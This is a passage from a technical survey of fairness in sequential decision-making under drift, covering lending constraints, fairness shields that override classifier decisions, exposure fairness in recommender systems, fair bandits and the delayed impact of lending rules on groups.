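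Du also ran a stricter test, with a tolerance of one point and an acceptance rate between 35 and 85 percent. The primal-dual method had the lower cumulative violation on German Credit, 383 against 446, while OFS was still slightly lower on COMPAS, 441 against 477. OFS earned exactly the same average reward on German Credit as before, which suggests that it went on accepting nearly everyone despite the new ceiling. A lender could meet both constraints by accepting 60 percent of each group, either by lottery or with separate cut-offs, so Du's claim that they are impossible to satisfy together is true only for a single cut-off.

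The theoretical support is a sketch of a proof that cumulative violation grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes the population settles into a stable state under any fixed cut-off, so it covers drift that the lender's decisions cause and that eventually stops, but not outside drift that continues whatever the lender does.

### Decision processes with changing transitions

Real lenders face both kinds of drift at once, because today's loans affect tomorrow's applicants and a recession can change that effect. A constrained Markov decision process with changing transitions can represent both. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm estimates the process from the data since its last restart, adds a bonus for situations that have rarely occurred, and adjusts a multiplier on the constraint.

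The learning algorithm needs to know in advance either a limit on how much the constraint and transitions change between restarts, or a number $\gamma$ such that some policy always satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least $\gamma$. In many applications $\gamma$ would be hard to find, but under demographic parity with a tolerance $\omega$, random acceptance always leaves a margin of $\omega$.

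With this second option and a small number of states, both regret and violation are at most of order

$$\frac{M^{2/3}\,B^{1/3}}{\gamma}$$

where $M$ is the number of episodes and $B$ combines the variation budget with the total change in the best policy. Ignoring the other factors, 1,000 episodes with $B = 8$ give 200, or 0.2 per episode. If $B$ grows in proportion to $M$, so does the bound. Halving the tolerance halves $\gamma$ and doubles the bound.

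For fairness, Ding and Lavaei's definition of a violation is a more serious limitation than the rate. They add up the shortfalls and surpluses from all episodes and count a violation only if the total is a shortfall. They explain that the constraint may fail in some episodes because it changes in unknown ways, and that supply chains and energy systems need to balance only in the long run. If the same sum were applied to the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, a gap in favour of A this year could cancel one in favour of B next year, much as at Oak Bank.

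Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, don't allow such offsets. If rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes, $T$, when compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraints on average. Their guarantee therefore weakens as the environment becomes less stable. It bounds both regret and violation by roughly $\sqrt{T} + C$, where $C$ measures the instability. Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, an instability of 50 raises the bound from 100 to 150, and an instability of 5,000 raises it to 5,100. Even a bound of 150 would allow a lender to exceed its tolerance by 20 percentage points in 750 episodes.

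## Correcting decisions as they are issued

A policy that is fair in expectation can still produce unfair outcomes. Suppose a lender accepts each applicant with a probability of 50 percent, and 50 people apply from each of two groups. Both groups have the same probability of acceptance, but about 27 percent of the time their actual acceptance rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. Relearning the policy can't prevent this, because the policy is already fair in expectation.

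A lender estimating the true gap would treat this difference as sampling error. Cano Córdoba (2025) argues in *Towards Responsible AI* that a large difference after a fixed number of decisions can also be a problem, even if it would eventually disappear. On this view, the decisions issued must be fair, as well as the probabilities behind them.

A shield is a program that sits between the decision-maker and the applicants and, unlike a monitor, can override each decision before the applicant receives it. It needs each applicant's group and the decision-maker's recommendation, but not the applicant's score or the reasoning behind the recommendation, so it can work even when the decision-maker is a neural network that nobody understands.

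The simplest shield accepts the next person if the acceptance rate so far is at or below a target and refuses them otherwise. Cano and colleagues point out that this works for any decision-maker, since one decision can move an average over $t$ decisions by at most $1/t$. But it ignores the recommendations, so the difficulty is to keep the record fair with as few overrides as possible.

### Finding the cheapest overrides

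*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) requires the gap in the record to be within the tolerance after $T$ decisions, whatever sequence of applicants and recommendations occurs. Each override of a recommendation has a cost, and the shield minimises the expected total cost. In the paper's example, a company in a bilingual country is hiring a customer service team and wants a balance between speakers of the two languages. The cost of an override is high if the candidate is clearly good or clearly bad, and low if the candidate is borderline.

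The calculation works backwards from the last decision. Let $n$ stand for the numbers of applicants and acceptances in each group so far, and let $v(n)$ be the lowest expected cost of finishing with a fair record. After the last decision, $v$ is zero if the gap is within the tolerance and infinite otherwise. Before that,

$$v(n) = \sum_x \theta(x)\,\min\big\{v(n_{\text{follow}}),\ c + v(n_{\text{override}})\big\}$$

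Here $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next applicant has a particular group, recommendation, and override cost $c$. The other two terms are the counts after following or overriding that recommendation. The infinite cost of an unfair ending rules out any choice that could lead to one.

For example, suppose the groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The company has accepted 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 7 of 18 from group B, and the last two applicants will both come from B. It must accept at least one of them to bring B to 8 out of 20, which is just within the tolerance. The classifier recommends refusing the first, and overriding that decision would cost 0.2. If the shield waits, it must accept the second applicant. The expected cost of waiting is 0.25 if the classifier is equally likely to recommend either decision and overriding a refusal costs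 0.5 on average. The shield therefore overrides now. If the first override cost 0.4, it would wait.

Tracking counts instead of full histories makes it practical to compute the shield. With two groups, two recommendations and two final decisions, 100 steps have $8^{100}$ possible histories, but these produce only about 4.6 million different sets of counts for demographic parity. Computing the shield took about one second.

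To enforce equal opportunity, the shield needs feedback after each decision on whether the person was qualified, even if they were refused, so it can't work with selective labels.

To guarantee fairness for every sequence of applicants, the shield must also allow for sequences that will almost never happen. For example, if the first 99 of 100 applicants come from group A and the last comes from group B, B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 100 percent. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, A's rate must already be at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent when the last applicant arrives.

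### Results over a single period

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on data about incomes, criminal reoffending, German borrowers and a bank's marketing campaign. They trained classifiers in five ways, four of which were designed to reduce unfairness, and set tolerances from 5 to 20 points. The shields always kept the record within the tolerance. Without a shield, it was outside the tolerance in 44 percent of cases for demographic parity, measured after 100 decisions, and in 65 percent for equal opportunity, measured after 75.

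The overrides made the decisions less accurate. With a 10-point tolerance and an ordinary classifier, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 8.7 percent, depending on the dataset and the groups, and enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by 3 to 59 percent. The equal opportunity loss for men and women in the German data was 54 percent. Cano Córdoba gives the accuracy of the unshielded classifier as 76 percent, so the shielded decisions would have been less accurate than a coin toss and of little use to a lender, despite their perfect compliance.

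Some of the loss probably came from overcorrection. In the thesis version of the experiments, the final gap averaged only 46 percent of the tolerance for demographic parity and 27 percent for equal opportunity. The researchers also computed the shields by assuming that acceptances and refusals were equally likely in every group, which describes these datasets poorly. This wrong assumption doesn't affect the fairness guarantee but can cause unnecessary overrides.

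### Repeated periods

Cano and colleagues describe three ways to extend the shield to a regulator's regular checks of the whole record.

The first, Static-Fair, resets the counts and reuses the same shield in each period. This can fail the way Elm Bank did, with parity in each phase but not over the year. The guarantee holds only if the two groups have equal numbers of applicants in every period.

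Static-BW, where BW stands for bounded welfare, keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, such as 45 to 55 percent, in every period. Each group's rate over all periods combined therefore also stays within the band, so the gap between groups is at most 10 points. A band this wide requires at least 10 applicants from each group per period. The method also prevents the lender from becoming much stricter or more generous as conditions change.

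A Dynamic shield recalculates from the whole record at the start of each period. If the gap so far is zero and the tolerance is 10 points, 20 past applicants from each group are enough for the guarantee to cover the next period. A Static-BW or Dynamic shield stops intervening until the next period when there are too few people for it to guarantee a fair record.

The table gives results for ten periods of 50 decisions each. The share of fair runs covers all tolerances, and the loss of accuracy is for a tolerance of 10 points under demographic parity.

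| Shield | Fair runs, demographic parity | Fair runs, equal opportunity | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 96% | 100% | 2.0–8.5% |
| Static-BW | 83% | 56% | 6.0–11.9% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 0.5–2.1% |

Dynamic was clearly the best at keeping the whole record fair. But a lender with a stepwise constraint needs a small gap between the groups' acceptance rates among each month's applicants, which Static-Fair guarantees if each period is a month. The thesis shows how Dynamic can fail to keep that gap small. With a tolerance of 20 points, it may accept 50 percent of A and 35 percent of B in one period, then 50 percent of A and 72 percent of B in the next. The second period has a gap of 22 points, but if the groups are the same size, the gap in the combined record is only 3.5 points.

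### Overrides that grow with unfairness

In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) criticise deterministic shields for switching abruptly between doing nothing and taking complete control. The clearest example is a "naive" shield, which intervenes only when the next decision would take the record out of bounds. Suppose the acceptance rate must stay between 40 and 60 percent, and a lender has accepted 40 of its first 100 applicants. Another refusal would reduce the rate to 40/101, or 39.6 percent, so the shield must accept the next person whatever the lender recommends. If the lender had accepted 41, the shield would have left the decision to the lender.

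A naive shield is also not designed to move the record away from the edge. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner therefore set two targets. The running target is a range, such as 40 to 60 percent, that the record should stay in from some point onwards. The limit target is a narrower range, or a single value such as 50 percent, that the record should approach in the long run.

The running target applies only after a burn-in time, because a short record may be unable to meet it. For example, a target of 60 to 70 percent is impossible after four candidates, when the nearest acceptance rates are 50 and 75 percent. It is possible after five candidates, but not after seven, when the nearest rates are 57 and 71 percent. The length of the burn-in is also a value judgement. A college might wait two years before judging a shield's effect on admissions, and the running target would not protect anyone who applied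 in those two years.

An energy shield overrides at random, with a probability that rises as the record moves away from a chosen pivot. It never overrides a decision that moves the record towards the pivot. If $\mu$ is the acceptance rate so far and $\kappa$ is the pivot, a quadratic energy function gives the override probability

$$\zeta(\mu) = \alpha(\mu-\kappa)^2$$

With the pivot at 0.5, $\alpha$ can be at most 4, since a larger value could give a probability above 1. At 40 acceptances in 100, even this steepest function overrides a refusal only 4 percent of the time. Otherwise the refusal stands, and the acceptance rate falls below the floor that the naive shield would have enforced.

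Gentle nudging can also miss the long-run target. Suppose the lender accepts 70 percent of applicants and the target is 50 percent. Above the pivot, the shield turns some acceptances into refusals, and the record settles where the resulting acceptance rate equals the record itself:

$$\mu = 0.7\left[1 - 4(\mu-0.5)^2\right]$$

The solution is $\mu = 9/14$, or about 0.643. The shield then overrides 8 percent of acceptances, which isn't nearly enough to bring the rate down to 50 percent. The record also stays outside a 40 to 60 percent running target.

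To settle at exactly 50 percent, the shield would have to override 2/7 of acceptances, about 29 percent, when the record is at 50 percent. The pivot would therefore have to be lower, because the energy is zero at the pivot. No quadratic function can do this here, since its value at 50 percent stays below 25 percent wherever the pivot is. An exponential function can:

$$\zeta(\mu) = 1 - e^{-\sigma(\mu-\kappa)^2}$$

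With a pivot of 0.45 and $\sigma = 135$, it gives the required 29 percent. The shield then overrides 20 percent of all decisions, the minimum needed to lower the acceptance rate from 70 percent to 50 percent.

### Guarantees and the choice of energy function

Cano and colleagues prove that when the lender's acceptance rate is fixed, the record converges to a single value $\mu^*$. They also bound the chance that it is outside the running target $[L,U]$ after $t$ decisions:

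$$P(\mu_t \notin [L,U]) \le e^{-t(L-\mu^*)^2/32} + e^{-t(U-\mu^*)^2/32}$$

The bound on the chance of a violation shrinks exponentially, so the chances at all later steps add up to a finite total. If the chance were the same at every step, the total would grow without limit.

The bound is very loose in practice. For a running target of 40 to 60 percent and a record that settles at 50, it gives no information for the first 2,200 decisions and falls below 5 percent only after about 11,800. A lender with no shield that accepted each person with a probability of 50 percent would have only a 3.5 percent chance of being outside the target after 100 decisions. The theorem as stated also requires the lender's own acceptance rate to be inside the running target, which excludes the lender that accepts 70 percent.

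The proof has a gap because it treats the strength of the shield's later corrections as fixed, when that strength depends on earlier random decisions. A similar bound should still hold, since the average drift never points away from the value where the record settles.

The synthesis procedure searches a family of energy functions, ordered from shallow to steep, for the shallowest one that meets both targets. A steeper function never increases the probability of a violation after the burn-in, so the procedure can use binary search. For each function it tests, it calculates the probability of a violation exactly over an initial stretch of decisions and uses the bound for the rest. Doubling the initial stretch makes the calculation take about four times as long, but the error shrinks exponentially as the stretch grows.

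### Two groups and a comparison

Monitoring a single acceptance rate is enough when accepting one side means refusing the other, as when two companies compete for the same advertising space. For demographic parity, the energy shield instead monitors the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates. When this difference is above the pivot, the shield sometimes overrides acceptances in group A and refusals in group B.

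Suppose the lender accepts 70 percent of A and 40 percent of B. To close the gap completely, the override probability must settle at

$$\frac{0.7-0.4}{1+0.7-0.4} \approx 0.23$$

A's acceptance rate then falls to 54 percent and B's rises to 54 percent. If A makes up 80 percent of applicants, the shield overrides about 16 percent of all decisions. But the short-term bound depends on the size of the smaller group. When B makes up 20 percent of applicants, the bound's exponential terms take five times as many decisions to reach the same level as in the version with a single acceptance rate.

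Cano and colleagues compared their energy shield with Static-Fair and Dynamic on the income, reoffending and German credit data, using 18 combinations of data, groups and classifiers. Each run had 500 decisions. The older shields had a tolerance of 15 points. The energy shield had a running target of 15 points and a limit target of 7.5 points.

| | Energy shield | Static-Fair | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
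| Gap after a third of the run | 4.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Gap at the end | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Overrides per run | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shield had the smallest average gap at the end, but it made four times as many overrides as Dynamic, which had a looser target and met it on average. A fairer comparison would also have given Dynamic a tolerance of 7.5 points. The energy shield didn't always meet its stricter target. For men and women in the German data, with an ordinary classifier, it averaged fewer than one override per run and ended with a gap of 9.5 points.

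In a separate test, a decision-maker accepted 30 percent of people, the running target was 40 to 60 percent, and the limit target was 49 to 51 percent. Older shields set to the running target kept the overall acceptance rate near the edge of that range. When set to the limit target instead, they overrode decisions much more often. The energy shield overrode more decisions than the older shields did under the running target but fewer than they did under the limit target, and it gradually moved the acceptance rate towards 50 percent.

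### When the decision-maker or the population changes

The single-period shield's guarantee covers every sequence of applicants and recommendations, so it holds whether a recession, a new classifier or the lender's own decisions change them. After such a change, the shield may override more recommendations than necessary, because it calculated the expected costs of overrides for a different population. Cano and colleagues suggest letting the probabilities $\theta(x)$ depend on earlier decisions, which would help with drift caused by the lender's decisions, but they leave this to future work.

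If the lender's acceptance rate is unknown but fixed, an energy shield can estimate it from the original recommendations, and the record still converges to the target. If the rate keeps changing in unknown ways, the record generally cannot converge to one value, but it eventually stays within a range. For the steepest quadratic function with its pivot at 50 percent, that range is 25 to 75 percent, even if the lender recommends refusing everybody. An exponential function with the same pivot and $\sigma = 128$, one of the functions used in the experiments, narrows the range to about 43 to 57 percent.

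Both kinds of protection apply to the accumulated record, so they can be slow to respond to a new gap. Suppose 1,000 people from each group have applied with no gap, and a recession then opens a 12-point gap among new applicants. A shield that only has to keep the gap in the whole record within five points need not correct anything until another 714 people from each group have applied. Resetting the counts every month would avoid this delay, but in a month with few applicants the shield would depend more on the order in which people arrive.

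### Paying for other people's history

Under a shield, an applicant's result can depend on the decisions made about earlier applicants. In the naive shield's example, the 101st applicant gets a loan if the lender has accepted 40 people but may not if it has accepted 41, even though the applicant is the same. When the shield turns an acceptance into a refusal, that person is refused because of earlier decisions they had no part in. The shield may also base the override on the person's group, which carries the same legal risk as separate cut-offs.

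Cano Córdoba, who is also the first author of the shield papers, accepts part of this objection, writing in the thesis that methods which adjust decisions after the fact "tend to compromise individual fairness", the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Cano Córdoba defends the practice at the level of groups with an example of the Dynamic shield, in which B can get a higher acceptance rate in the second period because it had a lower one in the first.

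A better argument for using history is Alamdari and colleagues' example of a doughnut server who has to remember who has already eaten. The server has the same customers throughout, but a lender's applicants are mostly new each time, as at Oak Bank, so the compensation usually goes to someone who didn't suffer the original disadvantage.

Override costs can limit the damage if they reflect the classifier's confidence, because the deterministic shield will then tend to override borderline cases. The energy shield makes the effect of past decisions more gradual, but its override probability depends only on the record of those decisions and whether the current one is to accept or reject. When acceptances must fall, it is therefore as likely to refuse the strongest applicant as one who barely qualified.

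## Recommender systems and drifting user preferences

A recommender system chooses the videos, products or articles a person sees. While a lender mostly handles applications from new people, a recommender serves the same users repeatedly. Its decisions affect both the quality of the recommendations users get and whether the people who make the items get an audience.

User-side fairness requires recommendations of equal quality for different groups of users, such as men and women. Item-side fairness concerns exposure, which is how often and how prominently the system shows an item. User-side fairness resembles equal opportunity, which *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) describes as taking users' true preferences into account. Equal exposure is closer to demographic parity, because it counts every showing whether or not the user wanted the item. Equal exposure for items can also mean unequal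 exposure for their providers. If every video gets the same exposure, a studio with 100 videos gets 100 times as much as a student with one. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) therefore adds up the exposure of all of a provider's items and compares the totals with a preset target.

A recommendation can change an item's group if the groups are "popular" and "unpopular", whereas a loan doesn't change the borrower's race or sex. Users' preferences also drift, whether because of outside events such as a World Cup or because of what the system has shown them, such as a month of football clips.

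### How an exposure quota goes out of date

Suppose a site has ten videos. It labels the two most watched videos, A and B, "popular" and the other eight "niche." It makes 1,000 recommendations a day, with 200 reserved for the popular videos and 800 for the niche ones. Last month, each video got about 100 recommendations a day.

This month a news story makes people curious about the subject of D, one of the niche videos. The site keeps its quota but fills each group's share with the videos users are most likely to click. D now gets 450 recommendations a day and the other seven niche videos get 50 each, while A gets 110 and B gets 90. Under the old labels, both groups still average 100 per video. But the two most watched videos are now D and A, and together they get 56 percent of the recommendations, instead of the popular pair's 20 percent under the quota. They average 280 each, compared with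 55 for the rest.

The same thing could happen without the news story if a few early clicks led the site to show D more often. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (2023) describes a failure like Elm Bank's, in which exposure is fair in each round but some items end up far ahead.

Updating the labels helps, but it can cause swings. D would join A under the limit of 200, and B would move to the niche group, where it could receive a large part of the 800 and become the next hit.

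### Constrained policy optimisation for exposure

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, built an algorithm for groups that change in this way. They define the popular group as the top 20 percent of items by number of showings and limit the ratio of popular to unpopular items in each list to $\alpha$. If a list has $K$ items and $C_t$ of them are popular, this means

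$$C_t \le \alpha' K, \qquad \alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

Equal exposure per item requires $\alpha = 20/80$, so popular items may fill at most 20 percent of the list.

The algorithm, FCPO, doesn't enforce this limit on each list. It enforces a discounted total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, C_t\right] \le \sum_t \gamma_c^t\, \alpha' K$$

As at Oak Bank, lists under the limit can therefore offset lists over it. The limit is also only an upper bound, so a policy that never shows a popular item satisfies it.

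FCPO chooses items from a user's profile and the last five items the user liked. One network predicts future clicks and another predicts how many popular items the policy will show. At each update, the algorithm looks for the change that most increases predicted clicks while keeping the predicted number of popular items within the limit. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions are reliable only for similar policies. If the change fails these checks when tried, the algorithm shrinks it and tries again.

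Ge and colleagues tested FCPO on two sets of film ratings from MovieLens, one with 100,000 ratings from 943 people and one with a million from 6,040. The baselines included matrix factorisation, which predicts ratings from hidden traits of users and films, and LIRD, a reinforcement learning recommender. They also re-ranked the output of matrix factorisation with an earlier method for fair exposure. The table gives results for lists of 20 films. Recall is the share of the films in a user's test data that also appeared in that user's list.

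| Method | Recall, 100,000 ratings | Popular films in list | Recall, 1 million ratings | Popular films in list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 7.4% | 100% | 4.7% | 100% |
| LIRD | 9.0% | 100% | 5.6% | 95% |
| Matrix factorisation, re-ranked | 4.2% | 91% | 3.2% | 99% |
| FCPO, limit of 100% | 14.5% | 86% | 8.0% | 92% |
| FCPO, limit of 80% | 10.4% | 66% | 6.4% | 71% |
| FCPO, limit of 40% | 3.3% | 37% | 3.7% | 61% |

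FCPO with the 80 percent limit beat all three baselines in the table on both recall and exposure. But its best recall came with a limit of 100 percent, which has no effect, so that result supports FCPO's recommender rather than its fairness constraint. Even the strictest limit allows popular films twice the share they would get under equal exposure. That limit cut recall by more than three quarters on the smaller dataset, and FCPO exceeded it by 21 percentage points on the larger one.

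In a longer test, Ge and colleagues made 400 recommendations in a row and let the popularity labels change. The re-ranking method got new labels only after every 100 recommendations, and its exposure improved only at those points. FCPO adjusted continuously and ended with much more equal exposure, although its results fluctuated more. The two methods updated at different rates, so the test can't separate the benefit of the constraint from that of frequent updates.

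### Equal quality for groups of users

Yoo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, measure the fairness gap in each period as the difference in recommendation quality between two groups of users. Their algorithm, FADE, updates the recommender at the end of every period using only the new data. Each update minimises the usual prediction loss plus a fairness loss weighted by $\lambda$.

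Recommendation quality depends on how the system sorts items, and sorting is a problem for training. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged and then suddenly swaps two items, so there is no smooth slope for the training method to follow. FADE instead takes one item the user liked and four random others, and uses a smooth approximation of the probability that the liked item ranks first. The gap $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages of this figure, and the fairness loss is

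$$\log(1+e^{\Delta})$$

Yoo and colleagues also tried a loss based on $|\Delta|$, but it made training unstable. Their chosen loss always favours the disadvantaged group, even after that group has moved ahead. Its slope is 0.55 when the group is 20 points behind and 0.45 when it is 20 points ahead, so FADE depends on the prediction loss to pull the gap back towards zero. They prove that some value of $\lambda$ prevents the gap from widening in a given update, assuming the prediction loss causes unfairness. The algorithm uses one fixed $\lambda$ throughout and sets no tolerance.

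Retraining on all the data at every update would give old preferences too much weight. In the MovieLens test, data from before the first update would still make up 71 percent of the total after six updates. Updating with new data alone gives the old data less weight, but the model then learns mostly from a few small batches. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend updating until performance starts to fall, retraining from scratch, and then updating again.

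FADE was tested on a MovieLens dataset of one million ratings, with women as the disadvantaged group, and on 83,147 ratings of women's clothing from the retailer ModCloth, with larger customers as the disadvantaged group. On average, the fairness loss narrowed the gap in recommendation quality between the groups by 49 percent and lowered overall quality by 2.4 percent. Quality rose by 2.1 percent for the disadvantaged group and fell by 3.4 percent for the other, so most of the narrowing came from worse recommendations for the better-served users.

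FADE also had a 37 percent smaller gap than a method that removes information about group membership from user profiles. Re-ranking finished lists often had little effect, because reordering can't make a list good if it contains few items a woman would like.

An update took about 3 seconds, compared with 824 for retraining with the same fairness loss. FADE's gap was 16 percent smaller than with retraining. The reported results on quality contradict each other. Without the fairness loss, retraining improved on the original model by 9.0 percent and updating by 4.6 percent, yet Yoo and colleagues also state that updating beat retraining in every case.

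### Newer targets for exposure

By 2025, FCPO had become a baseline for other methods. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* that a uniform exposure rule wastes showings on items people no longer want. In data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, more than 90 percent of short videos peaked in engagement within a week. Their method, LHRL, predicts whether a video is growing, mature or declining, and one part of the system uses that prediction to set fairness weights for the part that picks videos.

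They compared it with FCPO in simulations based on two Kuaishou datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand. The gap here is the absolute difference in exposure between item groups.

| Method | Reward, KuaiRec | Gap, KuaiRec | Reward, KuaiRand | Gap, KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, no fairness goal | 9.2 | 0.02 | 7.1 | 0.47 |
| FCPO | 6.8 | 0.61 | 11.0 | 0.31 |
| FCPO with video stages | 7.2 | 0.43 | 11.7 | 0.25 |
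| HER4IF (2024) | 13.8 | 0.01 | 11.1 | 0.22 |
| LHRL | 15.6 | 0.01 | 12.7 | 0.18 |

LHRL clearly beat FCPO on KuaiRec. On KuaiRand, the standard deviation of its gap across five runs was 0.27, larger than the gap itself, so its lead there is weak evidence. Adding video stages to FCPO helped on both datasets, which supports the main idea. But LHRL learned to show more videos in the mature stage and kept exposure low for those in the growth stage, even though one argument for it was that new videos miss out on early exposure.

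Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on new items in *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*. They split data from the games platform Steam into a training period and five later stages. By the fifth stage, games that had appeared since training made up 51 percent of what users chose, but two standard recommenders hardly showed them. The paper's fairness measure compares the mix of old and new items in each user's recommendations with the mix in that user's history. The target can therefore differ between users and change with their tastes. But a user's history also reflects what earlier recommenders showed, so someone who rarely saw new games may appear not to want them.

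In *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead try to change users' preferences, deliberately causing decision-driven drift. Every few steps, their system, HRL4PFG, sets a target resembling an unpopular item. It then recommends items near the target that the user should still like, and it earns a reward when the user's estimated preference moves closer to the target.

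In KuaiRec sessions of up to 30 videos, HRL4PFG earned a total reward of 30.0, compared with 17.4 for the best competitor. It also had the lowest Gini index, which measures inequality and ranges from 0 when every item gets equal exposure to nearly 100 percent when one item gets it all. The improvement was small, from 99.0 to 98.2 percent, which is like sharing all exposure equally among 60 of the 3,327 test videos instead of 33.

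The simulation also favours this approach. A session ends if the system shows three popular videos in a row, so avoiding popular videos leaves more time to earn rewards. The system also estimates preferences from recent interactions, so watching some unpopular videos can be enough to move the estimate towards them. A real user might watch them without any change in taste, or might object to a site that tries to change their taste.

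A simpler approach keeps the target fixed and corrects any shortfall. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026) describes a JPMorganChase system that gives each category of content a set share of the top position. In the paper's synthetic data, ranking by predicted clicks gave five categories between 11.5 and 28 percent of top positions each, against a target of 20. The system's controller raises the scores of categories that are below their target. It makes larger changes where the click predictions are uncertain, since departing from an unreliable ranking is less likely to lose clicks. On fairness alone, the controller did better than two learned policies.

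The correction applies to the running record, so a category that got 11.5 percent in the first half of the period needs 28.5 percent in the second half to finish at 20 percent. Chinta and colleagues leave targets that change over time to future work. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests using a fast controller to rank items and a slower process to set the exposure target.

### Never favouring a worse option

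A bandit algorithm learns by trying options and gets feedback only on the ones it chooses. A site that shows a video learns whether the user clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. The algorithm has to try some options that may be bad, and this may be unfair to the good ones it passes over.

A.R and Dukkipati (2020), in *A Regret Bound for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, study a strict rule for this situation. If $\pi_i^t$ is the probability of choosing option $i$ at time $t$ and $\mu_i^t$ is its average reward at that time, then

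$$\pi_i^t > \pi_j^t \quad \text{only if} \quad \mu_i^t > \mu_j^t$$

The rule must hold for all pairs of options at all times, with high probability. Earlier work satisfied it for fixed rewards. A.R and Dukkipati let each option's average reward change by less than $T^{-\kappa}$ per step, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\kappa$ is known.

Their algorithm computes a confidence interval for each option from its most recent results. Suppose the intervals for four videos' click rates are 6 to 8 percent, 5 to 6.5 percent, 4 to 5.5 percent, and 1 to 3 percent. The first video looks best, but the second might be just as good, so the algorithm must show both with the same probability. The third can't match the first, but it might match the second, so it must get that probability too. The fourth video's interval lies entirely below the others, so the algorithm shows it only in occasional rounds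 when it picks from all four at random. Those rounds are necessary because the fourth video may improve.

Unlike group parity, which protects groups regardless of merit, this rule protects individual options according to their merit. If every video from group B is known to be worse than every video from group A, the merit rule lets the site give B almost no exposure, while equal group exposure would require giving B half. The two rules can also conflict. A site that divides its recommendations equally between A's best video and B's best video achieves parity, but it breaks the merit rule if A's second-best video is better than B's best. Choosing among all videos at random satisfies both the merit rule and parity of exposure per video, but it ignores everything the site has learned.

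The regret bound is of order $k^{3/2}\,T^{1-\alpha/2}$ for $k$ options, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and $\alpha$ must be less than about $\kappa/2$. With a million recommendations and $\kappa = 1$, a click rate can move by at most one percentage point per 10,000 recommendations. The bound for ten videos is then about a million, which is as much regret as losing the whole reward on every recommendation. A.R and Dukkipati acknowledge that the bound needs a very long horizon when rewards change quickly. The fairness guarantee doesn't have this problem, but it can fail with about 6 percent probability in the same example.

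### Bandits with changing costs and constraints

A merit rule can't limit the share of exposure that goes to popular videos. *Bandits in Flux* covers such limits, including ones that change over time. Its method can be applied to a 40 percent limit by counting each popular recommendation as $+0.6$ and each unpopular one as $-0.4$. The running total stays at or below zero as long as popular videos make up no more than 40 percent of recommendations so far.

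After each choice, the algorithm lowers the probability of the chosen option if it led to a high loss or used up the limit. It divides the observed result by the probability of that choice, so that each result from a rarely chosen option counts for more. It also adjusts a multiplier on the constraint, as other primal-dual methods do. Every option keeps a small minimum probability, so the algorithm can detect when a bad option becomes good.

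Regret is at most of order $\min\{\sqrt{P_T T},\ V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}\}$, where $P_T$ measures how much the best choice moves and $V_T$ how much the costs change. Total violation is of order $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $V_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for the previous best method. Over 10,000 rounds with $V_T = 16$, these violation bounds are 100 and 2,000, ignoring constants. But for 25 videos and the 40 percent limit, the proof multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by at least 29 million, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything for any realistic number of recommendations.

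Violations in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total, so a site could show only popular videos in its first 400 recommendations and only unpopular ones in the next 600 and still have a total violation of zero. The theory also assumes that costs and constraints are fixed in advance, though the algorithm doesn't know them. It therefore covers drift caused by outside events, but not changes in users' tastes caused by the recommendations they saw.

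In a synthetic test with 25 options, the algorithm had lower costs and less violation than the previous method after tuning. The costs and constraints shifted by five options at a time, so the options that satisfied the constraint kept changing. The theorem requires some fixed mix of options to satisfy the constraint by a margin throughout. In this test, each option violated the constraint in at least three of the five positions, by as much as it satisfied it in the others. No fixed mix could therefore satisfy the constraint in all five positions, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this test.

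## Whether the groups end up better off

A lender can satisfy a fairness constraint in every round while the group it is meant to help becomes worse off. Demographic parity and equal opportunity limit the lender's decisions but don't limit what happens to people afterwards. To find out whether the groups benefit, researchers have to track another measure, such as each group's average credit score or qualification rate, and compare it with what would have happened without the constraint. This comparison is necessary because an economic boom can raise both groups' scores under almost any lending rule.

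### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out the effect of a single round. A borrower's score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. Let $s_G(x)$ be the share of group $G$ with score $x$, $\pi_G(x)$ the probability that they get a loan, and $c(x)$ the expected change in a borrower's score. The group's mean score then changes by

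$$\sum_x s_G(x)\,\pi_G(x)\,c(x)$$

A refused applicant's score counts as unchanged. If the lender starts with the highest scores and accepts more of a group, each extra loan at first raises the group's mean score. Later loans go to people who are likely to default, so the gain shrinks and can turn into a loss. Liu and colleagues plot this change against the share of the group accepted and call the graph the outcome curve.

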